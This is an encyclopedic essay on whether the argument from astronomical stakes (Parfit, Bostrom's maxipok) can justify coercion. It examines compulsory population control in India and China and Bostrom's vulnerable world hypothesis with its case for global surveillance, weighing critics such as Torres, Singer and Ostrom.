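# Astronomical stakes as a justification for coercion against catastrophe

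## The argument from astronomical stakes

In moral philosophy, the argument from astronomical stakes concerns how much people now alive should give up to avoid human extinction. Extinction would kill everyone living and prevent all later lives, which could outnumber the present ones by a million to one or more. "Astronomical stakes" means the value at risk when everyone who might ever live is counted. Philosophers who accept the argument conclude that even a very small cut in the risk is worth an enormous amount. They usually speak more broadly of existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The argument is one of the main supports for strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important choices.

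Much of this literature is about where to put money and effort, for instance whether a donor should fund asteroid detection or malaria nets. The question changes when lowering the risk of catastrophe means forcing people to do things. If a tiny cut in that risk outweighs almost any present loss, including loss of liberty, the argument seems to favour almost any restriction that would help at all.

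1. The future could hold a vast number of people.
2. Their lives count as much as ours.
3. We should rank our options by expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up.
4. Some coercive measure would lower the probability of human extinction.
5. So we would be right to impose that measure at almost any present cost.

A coercive measure is a restriction imposed by force or the threat of a penalty. Bans, detention, taxes and surveillance backed by police all qualify.

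### From Parfit to maxipok

The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the first two premises their best-known illustration in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the larger gap between peace and the first war, but he thought the gap between the two wars was "very much greater". Death counts alone cannot support that judgment, because in a world of eight billion people the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second only 80 million more. His reason was what the survivors would make possible. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If civilisation's whole possible history were a day, everything so far would fill a fraction of a second.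 The comparison includes no probabilities and does not cover what anyone may do to prevent the second war.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought in the numbers. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars, and supposed that each could sustain about 10¹⁰ people. On those figures every second of delay in settling the supercluster forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives. This looks like an argument for haste, but Bostrom drew a different lesson. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades, so it matters far more whether settlement happens than when. A single percentage point less existential risk would be worth a delay of over ten million years. (One per cent of a billion years is ten million.)

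Critics often quote the next line, in which reducing existential risk is "priority number one, two, three and four". That sentence begins "For standard utilitarians", which limits the claim to people who think the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. Bostrom also considered a version of utilitarianism that cares only about people who exist or will come to exist. On that view, extinction is bad because it would cut perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion lives then in progress. Bostrom placed a loss of that size in the same range as world poverty and disease, very important but not completely dominating. The loss would dominate again only if some people now alive have a fair chance of living long enough to enjoy the cosmic future. Bostrom thought we should give that possibility a probability of at least 1 per cent.

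Ten years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom turned the reasoning into a rule called maxipok: "Maximise the probability of an 'OK outcome', where an OK outcome is any outcome ..." The paper assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it occurs or on whether the person already exists. Bostrom calls this a simplified version of one class of moral theories and declines to argue that it is correct.

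In the same passage, Bostrom limited the rule to cases where we act out of "impersonal concern for humankind as a whole". He called it "at best" a rule of thumb and "not a principle of absolute validity", because there are moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. He meant it to help set priorities among altruistic projects. He also distinguished it from maximin, the rule of choosing whatever has the best worst case. Some risk of extinction will always remain, so the worst case is always extinction, and maximin implies that we should all "start partying as if there were no tomorrow".

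### One calculation

The most modest estimate in the 2013 paper leaves out space settlement and digital minds. A billion people live on Earth at any one time, for a billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Now suppose that some measure cuts the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻² and a millionth of it is 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is

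10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or a hundred million. The paper also has versions with far larger populations and far smaller probabilities, but this one is enough to show the mechanism.

Repeating the calculation for only the people now alive helps show whether a measure can be justified without appealing to the far future.

| Cut in the probability of extinction | Expected lives saved among 8 billion people now alive | Expected lives saved among 10¹⁶ future people |
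|---|---|---|
| One millionth of a percentage point | 80 | 100 million |
| One thousandth of a percentage point | 80,000 | 100 billion |
| One percentage point | 80 million | 100 trillion |

The figures in the bottom row would justify a good deal of coercion whether or not future people are counted, but in the top row almost all of the case for coercion depends on counting people who do not exist yet.

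If expected value is the only test, any restriction passes if its harm is smaller than the value of the hundred million lives. Suppose that a year in confinement is worth nothing to the person confined, which surely overstates the harm. Locking up everyone on Earth for a year would then lose eight billion years of life, while a hundred million lives of a hundred years each are worth ten billion. Imprisoning the whole human race for a year would therefore pass the test if it cut the risk of extinction by one part in a hundred million. If only people now alive count, the expected gain is 80 lives, or at most 8,000 years, which would not justify detaining ten thousand people for a year.

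No defender of the argument proposes confining everyone, and the calculation itself has to include side effects. Confinement would wreck food supplies and perhaps start wars, and if it raised the probability of extinction by even two parts in a hundred million, it would fail the argument's own test. Bostrom makes a related point about real institutions, warning that "speculative risk-mongering" could serve as an excuse for aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies and the loss of civil liberties, and that the net result could easily be more existential risk. Counting side effects protects against coercion only when they are forecast to outweigh the benefits, and it is doubtful that anyone can forecast extinction risk to eight decimal places.

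### Ranking an option and being allowed to take it

The conclusion does not follow from premises 3 and 4 alone, because a ranking by expected value identifies the option with the best prospects but does not show that anyone may carry it out. Consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its consequences are, closes this gap. A consequentialist who accepts the ranking must also accept that carrying out the best option is permissible.

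Most people believe that a sheriff may not frame an innocent man to stop a riot, even if the riot would kill five. Philosophers call such a limit a side constraint, meaning a moral limit on how people may be treated that holds even when breaking it would do more good. A side constraint rules out an action before its benefits and harms are weighed. If framing the man were merely a serious harm to be weighed with the rest, a large enough benefit could justify it, and 10¹⁶ lives would outweigh nearly any harm.

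This difference matters for coercion. A donor who gives up a holiday to fund asteroid detection chooses to make that sacrifice, while a person in detention has a sacrifice imposed by somebody else. Still, not all coercion breaks a side constraint. Nearly everyone who believes in rights also accepts speed limits and some taxation, so an opponent has to say which coercive measures wrong the people under them, and why.

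### The charge and the first reply

The philosopher Émile P. Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, stated the critics' worry bluntly in *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021), an essay for Current Affairs. If the end is a paradise with astronomical numbers of inhabitants, Torres asked, "would any means be off-limits?" The essay quotes a passage in which the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest that people evaluating actions can often begin by ignoring the effects of the first hundred or even thousand years, and use them mainly to break ties. On that view, the suffering a restriction causes this decade would also matter mainly as a tie-breaker. Torres acknowledged that some longtermists had begun to argue for constraints, but pointed out that Bostrom had defended keeping pre-emptive violence and global surveillance as options.

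Torres conflates two complaints that need different evidence. The first is that the argument, correctly followed, recommends atrocities in some circumstances. *A Harmful Idea*, Torres's later rejoinder to critics, cites an example from the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström in which Bostrom's reasoning supplies grounds for a nuclear strike on Germany. Häggström is broadly sympathetic to longtermism, so hostility does not explain the example. The second complaint is that people could misuse the argument. Torres told the magazine Farsight that "true believers" could use the ideology to justify extreme measures, including violence. That could be true even if the believers had misunderstood the argument.

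Peter Singer took up the second complaint, even though he is a utilitarian and has no side constraints to fall back on. In his column *The Hinge of History*, Singer (2021) observed that Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes, and that the Nazis found one in the "Thousand-Year Reich". He did not suggest that any present advocate would condone atrocities, but added that Marx never contemplated a regime of terror either. He advised reducing extinction risk by means that also benefit people now and in the near future, such as educating them and helping them escape poverty.

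Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the column was reposted, were not persuaded. One objected that someone could have made the same comparison against the young Singer, warning that caring about billions of farmed animals would one day excuse violence against people. Another answered that some moral views rule out atrocities on principle, whereas a utilitarian rules them out only because of the expected consequences. That seems to be the real difference. Any cause can attract fanatics, but when the numbers are astronomical, the consequences may stop ruling anything out for someone with no other moral commitments. Singer's practical advice is harder to accept as it stands, because the column offers no evidence that fighting poverty lowers extinction risk about as well as work aimed directly at it. The column does suggest a good test for a coercive measure, which is whether the people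 living under it would have reason to want it anyway.

Defenders first reply that maxipok only ranks altruistic goals, and that critics misread it when they take it to license violating rights in pursuit of the top one. The text supports the defenders. Besides the limits in the 2013 paper, the question-and-answer page on Bostrom's website *Existential Risk* says that we might sometimes have reasons for action other than minimising existential risk. Defenders also complained that Torres had quoted the "priority number one" line without its opening words about utilitarians, and objected that Bostrom is not a consequentialist. Torres replied that the criticism was aimed at the view rather than at Bostrom, and that the view gets most of its force from total utilitarianism.

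Bostrom did not assert the conclusion in line 5, and it is unfair to write as though he had. But saying that there are other moral ends doesn't establish how much they weigh. A rule of thumb that yields to rights only when little is at stake would offer no protection in the cases that worry the critics. Bostrom's caveats also wouldn't stop a consequentialist who accepts the premises from drawing the conclusion. Among the defenses, *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* grants that many of the criticisms of Bostrom are fair, but argues that they don't apply to later versions of the argument by Toby Ord, Greaves and MacAskill.

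### Where the argument can be resisted

Premise 1 depends on a forecast, because the figure of 10¹⁶ lives is based on the assumption that humanity, after surviving the present danger, will keep surviving others for a billion years.

Torres accepts the claim in Premise 2 that a person's date of birth makes no moral difference, but rejects its other claim, that it is a loss when a possible person never comes to exist. In Torres's example, Joey hides a nuclear bomb that will kill a million people in a thousand years, and Suzy builds a technology that will prevent a million people from being born in a thousand years. If only total value counts, the two acts are equally bad, and anyone prepared to torture Joey to stop the bomb should also be prepared to torture Suzy. Torres finds the idea of torturing Suzy monstrous. Torres also accepts that, on this view, if everyone alive became sterile, the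 absence of later generations would not be a further loss beyond the sadness of the living. For anyone who agrees with Torres, the middle column of the table applies, and a measure has to cut the risk substantially before it can justify much coercion.

Premise 3 can fail when probabilities are tiny, because it is not obvious that a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of something enormous should outweigh a certain and serious harm. Premise 4 is an empirical claim about each particular measure. It is worth taking seriously, since Bostrom holds that most existential risk comes from human activity and that some future dangers might require states to monitor every significant group or individual. But someone still has to show that the measure would work and would not create dangers of its own.

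One can also accept all four premises and reject the conclusion without appealing to rights. In *Against Maxipok*, a summary of a longer 2026 paper, MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero but lock in authoritarian rule, making all future civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. The expected value of the future is 99 per cent of its full value under the status quo and 95 per cent under the world government. Maxipok favours the world government even though the status quo has the higher expected value. The larger the future population, the greater the loss, so in this example astronomical numbers count against coercion. But this result depends on the oppression lasting, because if it ended after fifty years, the world government would have the higher expected value.

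The argument must still show that the best option is permissible. Someone who believes in side constraints can accept every number above and still refuse to lock up innocent people. It is unclear whether such constraints hold when the stakes are this large, since many who believe in them also think they can be overridden when enough lives are at stake, and Greaves and MacAskill have argued that the far future makes the stakes large enough.

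## Compulsory population control in the 1970s and 1980s

In the late 1960s many scientists expected population growth to cause famine within a decade or two, and some argued that voluntary birth control could not prevent it. By the early 1980s India's government had sterilised millions of people, many under duress, and China's had begun to limit most couples to one or two children. This is probably the largest modern case in which predictions of catastrophe accompanied mass coercion. The case tests the argument from astronomical stakes only in part, because the writers involved feared famine and social collapse more than extinction, and hardly any of them counted people not yet born among those at stake. It is directly relevant to that argument's fourth premise, that a given coercive measure would lower the risk.

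### Hardin's commons

Garrett Hardin, an American biologist, supplied the theory in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, published in *Science* in 1968. He asked readers to picture a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps everything it earns, while all the herders share the damage from overgrazing. Suppose ten herders use the pasture, and an extra cow earns its owner 100 but destroys grass worth 150, or 15 for each herder. The owner gains 85 overall. If all ten add a cow, each gains 100 but loses 150, ending up 50 worse off. A herder who holds back while the other nine go ahead does even worse, losing 135. Hardin concluded that freedom in a commons brings ruin to all. He later narrowed the claim, in a passage kept online by The Garrett Hardin Society, to an "unmanaged commons" under "conditions of overpopulation".

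Hardin thought family size worked the same way. In a welfare state, the public helps feed and school children whose parents cannot afford to, so parents get the benefit of another child but pass part of the cost to everyone else. He expected appeals to conscience to fail because people who heeded them would have fewer children than people who ignored them, and the conscientious would dwindle over the generations.

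Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". His examples of coercion included taxes and parking fines, which leave people free to do something if they pay, and he named no particular penalty for large families. But only a majority had to agree, so the minority would face coercion it had not agreed to. He also wrote that injustice "is preferable to total ruin". That claim has the same form as the argument from astronomical stakes, with ruin in place of extinction, and Hardin didn't say how probable the ruin must be or how much injustice it could excuse. His view of population size was nearly the opposite of Bostrom's. He wanted fewer people, and he rejected the goal of the greatest good for the greatest number because a finite world cannot hold both the most people and the most good for each.

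By 1974 Hardin had dropped his earlier condition that coercion be mutually agreed upon. In two essays on what he called lifeboat ethics, he compared each rich nation to a lifeboat with fifty people aboard and room for ten more, while a hundred others swim around it. Taking in everyone would sink the boat. Taking ten would use up the margin of safety, and there would be no good way to choose them. Hardin would take none, which in practice meant ending food aid to fast-growing poor countries and closing the border to immigrants. One of his examples was India, which had 600 million people and was adding 15 million a year. Closing a border is coercion, though withholding aid is not, and people in the poor countries have no vote on either. The comparison also relies on the boat's capacity being fixed, when the main dispute was whether farmers could grow more food.

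### Heilbroner and Ophuls on authoritarian rule

In *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974), Robert Heilbroner, an economist at the New School in New York, suggested that survival might depend on governments that could command far more obedience than a democracy can. He expected population growth to overwhelm many poor countries and bring harsh governments to power there. Some of those governments would acquire nuclear weapons and might use them to demand a share of the rich world's wealth. Meanwhile, industrial growth would have to stop because of pollution and, eventually, the heat from energy use. Without growth, one group could gain only at another's expense. According to Todd Gitlin's *Coping with the Future*, Heilbroner saw two ways to ease that conflict: the upper middle class could give up much of its income, or growth could continue in services. He doubted that democracies would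 manage it.

Heilbroner offered this as an unwelcome prediction. A hostile reviewer at Kirkus Reviews (1974) noted that Heilbroner was "pained by his own conclusions" and feared that people in power would feel less pain and do more mischief. The political scientist Victor Ferkiss (1975), in *Christianity and the Fear of the Future*, reported that Heilbroner had since begun to view the coming order more favorably, as a "monastic" socialism. His example was Maoist China, where he believed people cooperated without feeling any less free.

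Ferkiss agreed that growth had limits but thought that societies could change course without dictatorship. He pointed out that federal lending rules and highway spending had built the American suburb without forcing anyone to move there. Those policies still involve some coercion, since they rest on taxes and law. The disagreement was about how much coercion, and what kind, a society needs.

The far future carried little weight in these arguments for compulsory population control. Heilbroner's opening words, reprinted in *Is there hope for man?*, concern life on earth "now and for the relatively few generations" that people can imagine. In a 1975 essay, *What Has Posterity Ever Done for Me?*, he admitted that no rational argument could make him care about distant descendants, although he did care.

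William Ophuls, a political scientist and former American diplomat, gave the argument its most general form in *Ecology and the Politics of Scarcity* (1977). He had already explained the reasoning to the magazine Mother Earth News. His example assumed that people use only 10 per cent of what the Earth can sustain and that their demands grow by 5 per cent a year. Demand would double about every 15 years, pass 80 per cent around 2018 and reach the limit a few years later. Liberal politics had developed on the assumption that there would always be more to share out. Under scarcity, Ophuls thought, society would come to resemble Plato's ship on a dangerous voyage, whose passengers have good reason to obey the ablest navigator. He contrasted this with Aristotle's dinner party, where the diners judge the cook. He expected societies to become "more authoritarian and less libertarian".

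Ophuls called the dangers "enormous", because rulers who do not answer to the people may stop governing for them. When the interviewer asked how to select the captain, he said he ran out of words. This is a serious gap in his argument. A dangerous voyage is a reason to want a good captain, but it supports authoritarian rule only if people can find a good captain and remove a bad one. Elections are the usual way to remove a bad one. Some recent writers have nonetheless revived the argument in response to climate change.

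### India's Emergency, 1975 to 1977

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, made the best-known forecast in *The Population Bomb* (1968), which he wrote with his wife Anne. The book sold over two million copies and began by announcing that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Ehrlich could not see how India could feed 200 million more people by 1980. When an Indian minister proposed sterilising every man with three or more children, Ehrlich thought the United States should have offered helicopters and surgical instruments, and he called this "coercion in a good cause".

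India had run a family planning programme since 1952, well before Hardin or Ehrlich wrote, and foreign governments had pressed it to do more. During the drought of 1965 to 1967, President Lyndon Johnson released American wheat a little at a time, partly to get India to change its farm and population policies. The World Bank, Sweden and the United Nations' population fund later helped fund the programme. According to The New York Review of Books, the American delegation to the UN's 1974 population conference in Bucharest led the countries that saw population growth as a threat to living standards. Karan Singh, India's health minister, replied that development was the best contraceptive.

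In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency, jailed her opponents and censored the press. The following April, Singh reversed his position, announcing that India could not wait for education and economic growth to lower the birth rate and warning of a billion Indians by 2000. His new policy raised the minimum age of marriage, increased payments to people who accepted sterilisation, tied some central funding for the states to their results, and left states free to make sterilisation compulsory. Maharashtra's legislature passed a compulsory sterilisation law, but it never took effect. Most of the coercion came from officials with quotas to fill, who withheld teachers' pay and made loans, licences and ration cards conditional on a sterilisation certificate. In some places police rounded men up. Survivors recalled in The Week's *50 years after Emergency India confronts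 its sterilisation past* (2025) that some rural families began dressing their toddlers, who had usually gone naked, out of fear of the sterilisers.

The official figures come from the Shah Commission, which investigated the Emergency after it ended. In 1975–76 the government set a target of 2,485,000 sterilisations and carried out 2,624,755. It raised the target for 1976–77 to 4,255,500. NewsDrum's *Over 1.07 cr sterilised during Emergency, exceeding target of 67.4 lakh* gives a two-year total of more than 10.7 million, which leaves about 8.1 million for the second year, almost double the target. Andhra Pradesh fell well short of its quota in the first year, with 165,163 operations, then performed 741,713 in the second. *Male sterilization and violence*, a 2026 paper, gives a slightly higher total of 8.3 million for the main campaign. Most of the patients were men, with 6.2 million vasectomies,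 up from about 1.5 million the year before.

In August 2025 the government told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, that the commission had received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to sterilisation and 548 complaints that officials had sterilised unmarried people. The reported deaths amount to one for every 6,000 operations. The true number was probably higher, since families had little reason to trust the authorities with a complaint.

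The government's motives were mixed. Sanjay Gandhi, the prime minister's son, drove the campaign without holding any government office. Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations* quotes the historian Ramachandra Guha, who thought that Sanjay Gandhi's other projects were too humdrum to make a leader's name, but that "everyone acknowledged" population control was vital to the nation's survival. The belief in catastrophe made the campaign respectable, and Sanjay Gandhi's ambition helps explain its speed. Poor people and castes outside the elite bore a disproportionate share of the burden.

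Hardin's formula required a majority to agree to the coercion, and Gandhi's government did not have that agreement. Gandhi had postponed the elections due in 1976. When she held them in March 1977, she lost, most heavily in the northern states where the campaign had been harshest. Sterilisations fell below a million the next year, and later governments turned to voluntary programmes, aimed mainly at women.

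### China from 1980

China's leaders were motivated more by a desire for faster economic growth than by fear of famine. Deng Xiaoping had set goals for income per person by 2000, and every additional birth made those goals harder to reach. Their population forecasts came from Song Jian, a missile scientist who applied control theory, the mathematics used to steer rockets. In 1978 Song had met European researchers doing similar work in the spirit of *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report to the Club of Rome that projected a collapse from unchecked growth.

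Song's team assumed a number of children per woman, held it constant, and calculated the population a century ahead. At three children per woman, China would have about 4.3 billion people by 2080. At 2.3, roughly the team's estimate for 1978, it would have 2.1 billion. With one child per couple, the population would peak at just over a billion around 2004 and then fall. The team put the ideal population at 650 to 700 million. The arithmetic was sound, but nobody had good reason to expect Chinese women to have the same number of children for a hundred years. The projections left out how parents might respond to rising incomes, schooling or city life.

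In September 1980 the Communist Party asked its members to have one child each, and local governments turned the request into a rule backed by fines, dismissals and forced medical procedures. In 1983 the family planning minister, Qian Xinzhong, ordered officials to fit an intrauterine device after a woman's first birth, sterilise one partner after a couple's second, and abort unauthorised pregnancies. Official statistics for that year record about 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions. After the Party relaxed the rule in 1984, many rural couples could have a second child if their first was a girl. Forced abortions, some late in pregnancy, continued for decades. A preference for sons, combined with ultrasound scans, pushed the sex ratio at birth to about 118 boys for every 100 girls by 2005, compared with a natural ratio of about 105.

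Foreign institutions approved for a time. The UN population fund committed $50 million to China from 1980, and in 1983 the UN gave its first population award jointly to Qian and Indira Gandhi. The United States cut its contributions to the fund from 1985 because of the coercion in China.

It is hard to say how much the Western writers contributed to the two programmes. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, argues that Ehrlich's overemphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies in parts of the world. Ehrlich plausibly influenced the general climate of opinion and the donors. But Hardin's essay contains no plan for forced surgery, Heilbroner was writing about the end of industrial growth, and both governments had reasons of their own. The philosophy of catastrophe made it harder for outsiders to object to the programmes, but blaming them on it overstates its influence.

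### Famine and fertility

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ehrlich, 1968: hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s | Famines killed a few million people in the decade |
| Ehrlich, 1968: the world's death rate would rise substantially | It fell from 13 per 1,000 in 1965–74 to 10 per 1,000 in 1985–90 |
| Singh, 1976: India might have a billion people by 2000 | It did, and had no famine |
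| Song, 1980: 2.1 billion Chinese by 2080, at 2.3 children per woman | Fertility fell to about one child per woman by 2023, and the population began to shrink in 2022 |

Ehrlich later estimated that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968. That figure includes chronic malnutrition and covers forty years, so it does not support a forecast about one decade. The Indian row is the most instructive, because the population forecast came true and the expected disaster did not follow. New varieties of wheat and rice, with more irrigation and fertiliser, raised harvests faster than the population grew. The worst famine of the century had come a decade before Ehrlich's book, in China between 1959 and 1961, when a government with nearly unlimited power over its people forced farmers into communes and took their grain. The economist Amartya Sen observed that democracies with a free press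 have almost never had a major famine. This is strong evidence against Heilbroner's assumption that a hungry country needs obedience most.

Fertility also fell in places that did not compel anyone. Sen compared China under the one-child rule with the Indian state of Kerala, where most women could read. Between 1979 and 1991, fertility fell from 3.0 to 1.8 children per woman in Kerala and from 2.8 to 2.0 in China. Thailand's fell from more than five to about two between 1970 and 1990, with free contraceptives and cheerful publicity. China's own fertility had already dropped from almost six in 1970 to fewer than three by 1979, before the one-child rule, though under an earlier campaign that used a good deal of pressure. From 1985, the Chinese county of Yicheng let couples have two children if they married late and spaced the births, and its population grew more slowly than the country's between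 the 1982 and 2000 censuses. Gulf News' *A population control policy stuck in the past* credits India's later fertility decline mainly to social and economic progress.

Chinese officials have said that their policy prevented 400 million births. That figure counts from the early 1970s, so it includes the large fall in fertility before 1980. The demographer Daniel Goodkind has defended estimates of this size for the whole period of birth planning, arguing that China's fertility would otherwise have followed that of countries at a similar income level. The dispute is over which countries make a fair comparison, and coercion probably did speed up the decline to some extent. China allowed all couples two children from 2016 and three from 2021, but annual births still halved between 2016 and 2023. Moss (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich's Population Predictions Were Wrong. And Harmful*, lists China with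 South Korea, Japan and Singapore among the countries now worried about having too few children.

### Ostrom's reply

Hardin and Ophuls also made the theoretical claim that people who share a resource cannot restrain themselves unless a higher authority forces them to. In 1973 Ophuls called the case for "government with major coercive powers" overwhelming. The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom quoted that line near the start of *Governing the Commons* (1990) and set out to test the claim against real pastures, forests, fisheries and canals.

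Elinor Ostrom found many commons that their users had managed for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Fishers at Alanya in Turkey drew lots for fishing spots each season and then moved one spot along each day, so everyone got a turn at the best places, and anyone who took another's spot would meet the fisher whose turn it was. The users of such commons decided who belonged, wrote rules to suit local conditions, watched each other, and punished a first offence lightly. These systems did use coercion, but it came from people who had made the rules and lived under them, which is closer to Hardin's "mutual coercion" than the population control imposed by the Indian and Chinese governments.

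Ostrom also showed how a central authority can make matters worse. In her example, two herders can each keep to a fair share or overgraze. If both show restraint, each earns 10. If both overgraze, each earns nothing, and if only one does, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. Each herder earns more by overgrazing whatever the other does, so both overgraze and earn nothing. A government that fines every overgrazer 2, and nobody else, solves the problem, because overgrazing alone then earns only 9.

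Now suppose that officials judge correctly only 70 per cent of the time, so they fine 70 per cent of herders who overgraze and 30 per cent of those who show restraint. A herder whose neighbour shows restraint earns 10 − 0.6 = 9.4 on average by doing the same, and 11 − 1.4 = 9.6 by overgrazing. A herder whose neighbour overgrazes loses 1.6 on average by showing restraint, and 1.4 by overgrazing. Both herders therefore overgraze again, and the fines leave each of them 1.4 worse off on average than with no government. With these payoffs, the fines prevent overgrazing only if officials are right more than 75 per cent of the time.

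The successful commons that Elinor Ostrom studied involved between 50 and about 15,000 people, who mostly knew each other and could see what their neighbours were doing. She also described fisheries and irrigation schemes that failed. Her cases refute the claim that only a Leviathan can save a commons, but they leave open how much central force a global danger would need, because a village that can expel a cheat still can't stop a distant laboratory from making a dangerous virus.

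### What a failed forecast proves

A defender of coercion against catastrophe can reply that the planners' factual errors do not refute their principle. This reply has some merit, since one false alarm is no reason to forbid fire brigades from ever breaking down doors. The fear was reasonable in 1968, because India had just had two failed monsoons and depended partly on American grain. Norman Borlaug, who won the 1970 Nobel Peace Prize for the new wheat, warned in his Nobel lecture that it had provided only a few decades of relief. The political theorist Ross Mittiga, who defends some emergency powers, requires any such measure to be necessary, likely to succeed and proportionate. He holds that forced abortion and sterilisation do not meet those conditions, partly because economic growth better explains the fall in fertility.

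Given what many people believed at the time, coercion could seem justified without any appeal to distant generations. Suppose an official saw a 10 per cent chance of a famine that would kill 100 million people, and thought compulsory sterilisation would cut the toll by 1 per cent. The expected saving is 100,000 lives, against 1,774 reported deaths. Requiring that a measure be justified by the lives of people now alive therefore doesn't protect against a bad forecast. The weakest figure in this calculation is the 1 per cent, because Ehrlich had said that no programme could avert the famines of the 1970s, and preventing a birth in 1976 saves very little grain before 1980.

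Better information was also available by the time the coercion began. India had a record grain harvest in 1975–76, just before the mass sterilisations, and Ehrlich had already cut a prediction about India's dependence on food imports from his 1971 edition. China's fertility had halved before Song's projections reached the leadership. So the error was partly a failure to respond to new evidence. Censorship made that failure worse, because Indian newspapers could not report the abuses and Chinese demographers who favoured a two-child rule could not make their case in public. Indian voters ended their country's programme within a year of its launch, while China's lasted for 35 years.

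Ehrlich had considered the possibility that he was wrong and concluded that his proposals would benefit humanity anyway. That is a fair defence of clinics, contraceptives and better seed, which people would have wanted even if no famine were coming. It doesn't justify compulsory sterilisation, which is usually permanent and gives its victims nothing in return if the disaster never arrives. Ehrlich's forecast had a date, so people could see when it failed. Forecasts of extinction are much harder to check, and a believer in astronomical stakes could keep a restriction in place for as long as any small probability of disaster remained.

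## Bostrom's proposal for worldwide surveillance

In his best-known argument about coercion, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) asked what governments would have to do if some discovery let almost anyone destroy a city. He answered that they might have to watch everyone on Earth, all the time. Unlike Ehrlich's forecast, the argument sets no date for the disaster and names no particular invention. Torres criticized longtermism for Bostrom's openness to global surveillance, but this argument for it does not depend on counting people not yet born.

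### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do some harm or bring mixed results. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black one so far, and Bostrom credits luck rather than careful policy.

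Bostrom illustrates the danger by changing one fact in the history of the atomic bomb. On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. In this scenario, Szilard cannot persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them the secret. If the American government closes the physics departments, students will wonder why, and some will guess correctly. In the optimistic version, after a few cities are destroyed, governments confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes, pay informants and perhaps execute offenders on the spot. In the pessimistic version,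 order breaks down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. If technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
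- No authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

It is hard to see how anyone could test the vulnerable world hypothesis, because it concerns every technology that people might ever invent, and nobody can examine most of those now, as Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, does offer a reason to take it seriously. Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fire would be unknown there, and the idea would seem absurd. But a chemist who learned to make a little oxygen and a hot spark could start a blaze that fed on the sand and the air and spread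 across the planet. Nielsen has made only rough checks of the chemistry, but the example still shows that a civilisation could be vulnerable without any hint of it. Nielsen calls the rival view, that such inventions are extremely unlikely, the Friendly World Hypothesis, and suspects that most technologists hold it without ever having argued for it.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

In the "easy nukes" story, too many people can cause mass destruction. How easy an attack must be to threaten civilisation depends on how much damage each attack does. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive. If five such people could instead make a germ that killed billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

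In a scenario Bostrom calls "safe first strike", the danger comes from governments. During the Cold War, each superpower could retaliate after an attack, partly because neither was thought able to find all of the other's missile submarines. If submarines had been easy to track, the side that struck first might have escaped almost unharmed, and each side would have had reason to fear that the other would strike if it waited.

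In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, catastrophe can happen without anyone intending it. If the climate were several times as sensitive to carbon dioxide, ordinary driving and farming might heat the world by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about three. Bostrom suspects that half of humanity would do something ruinous when enough people did it, if it saved them less than 1 per cent of their annual income.

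Finally, an accident could destroy civilisation even if everyone cooperated. Bostrom's example is "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment starts a process that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but experts make mistakes. In 1954 American scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons from the Castle Bravo nuclear test and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute.

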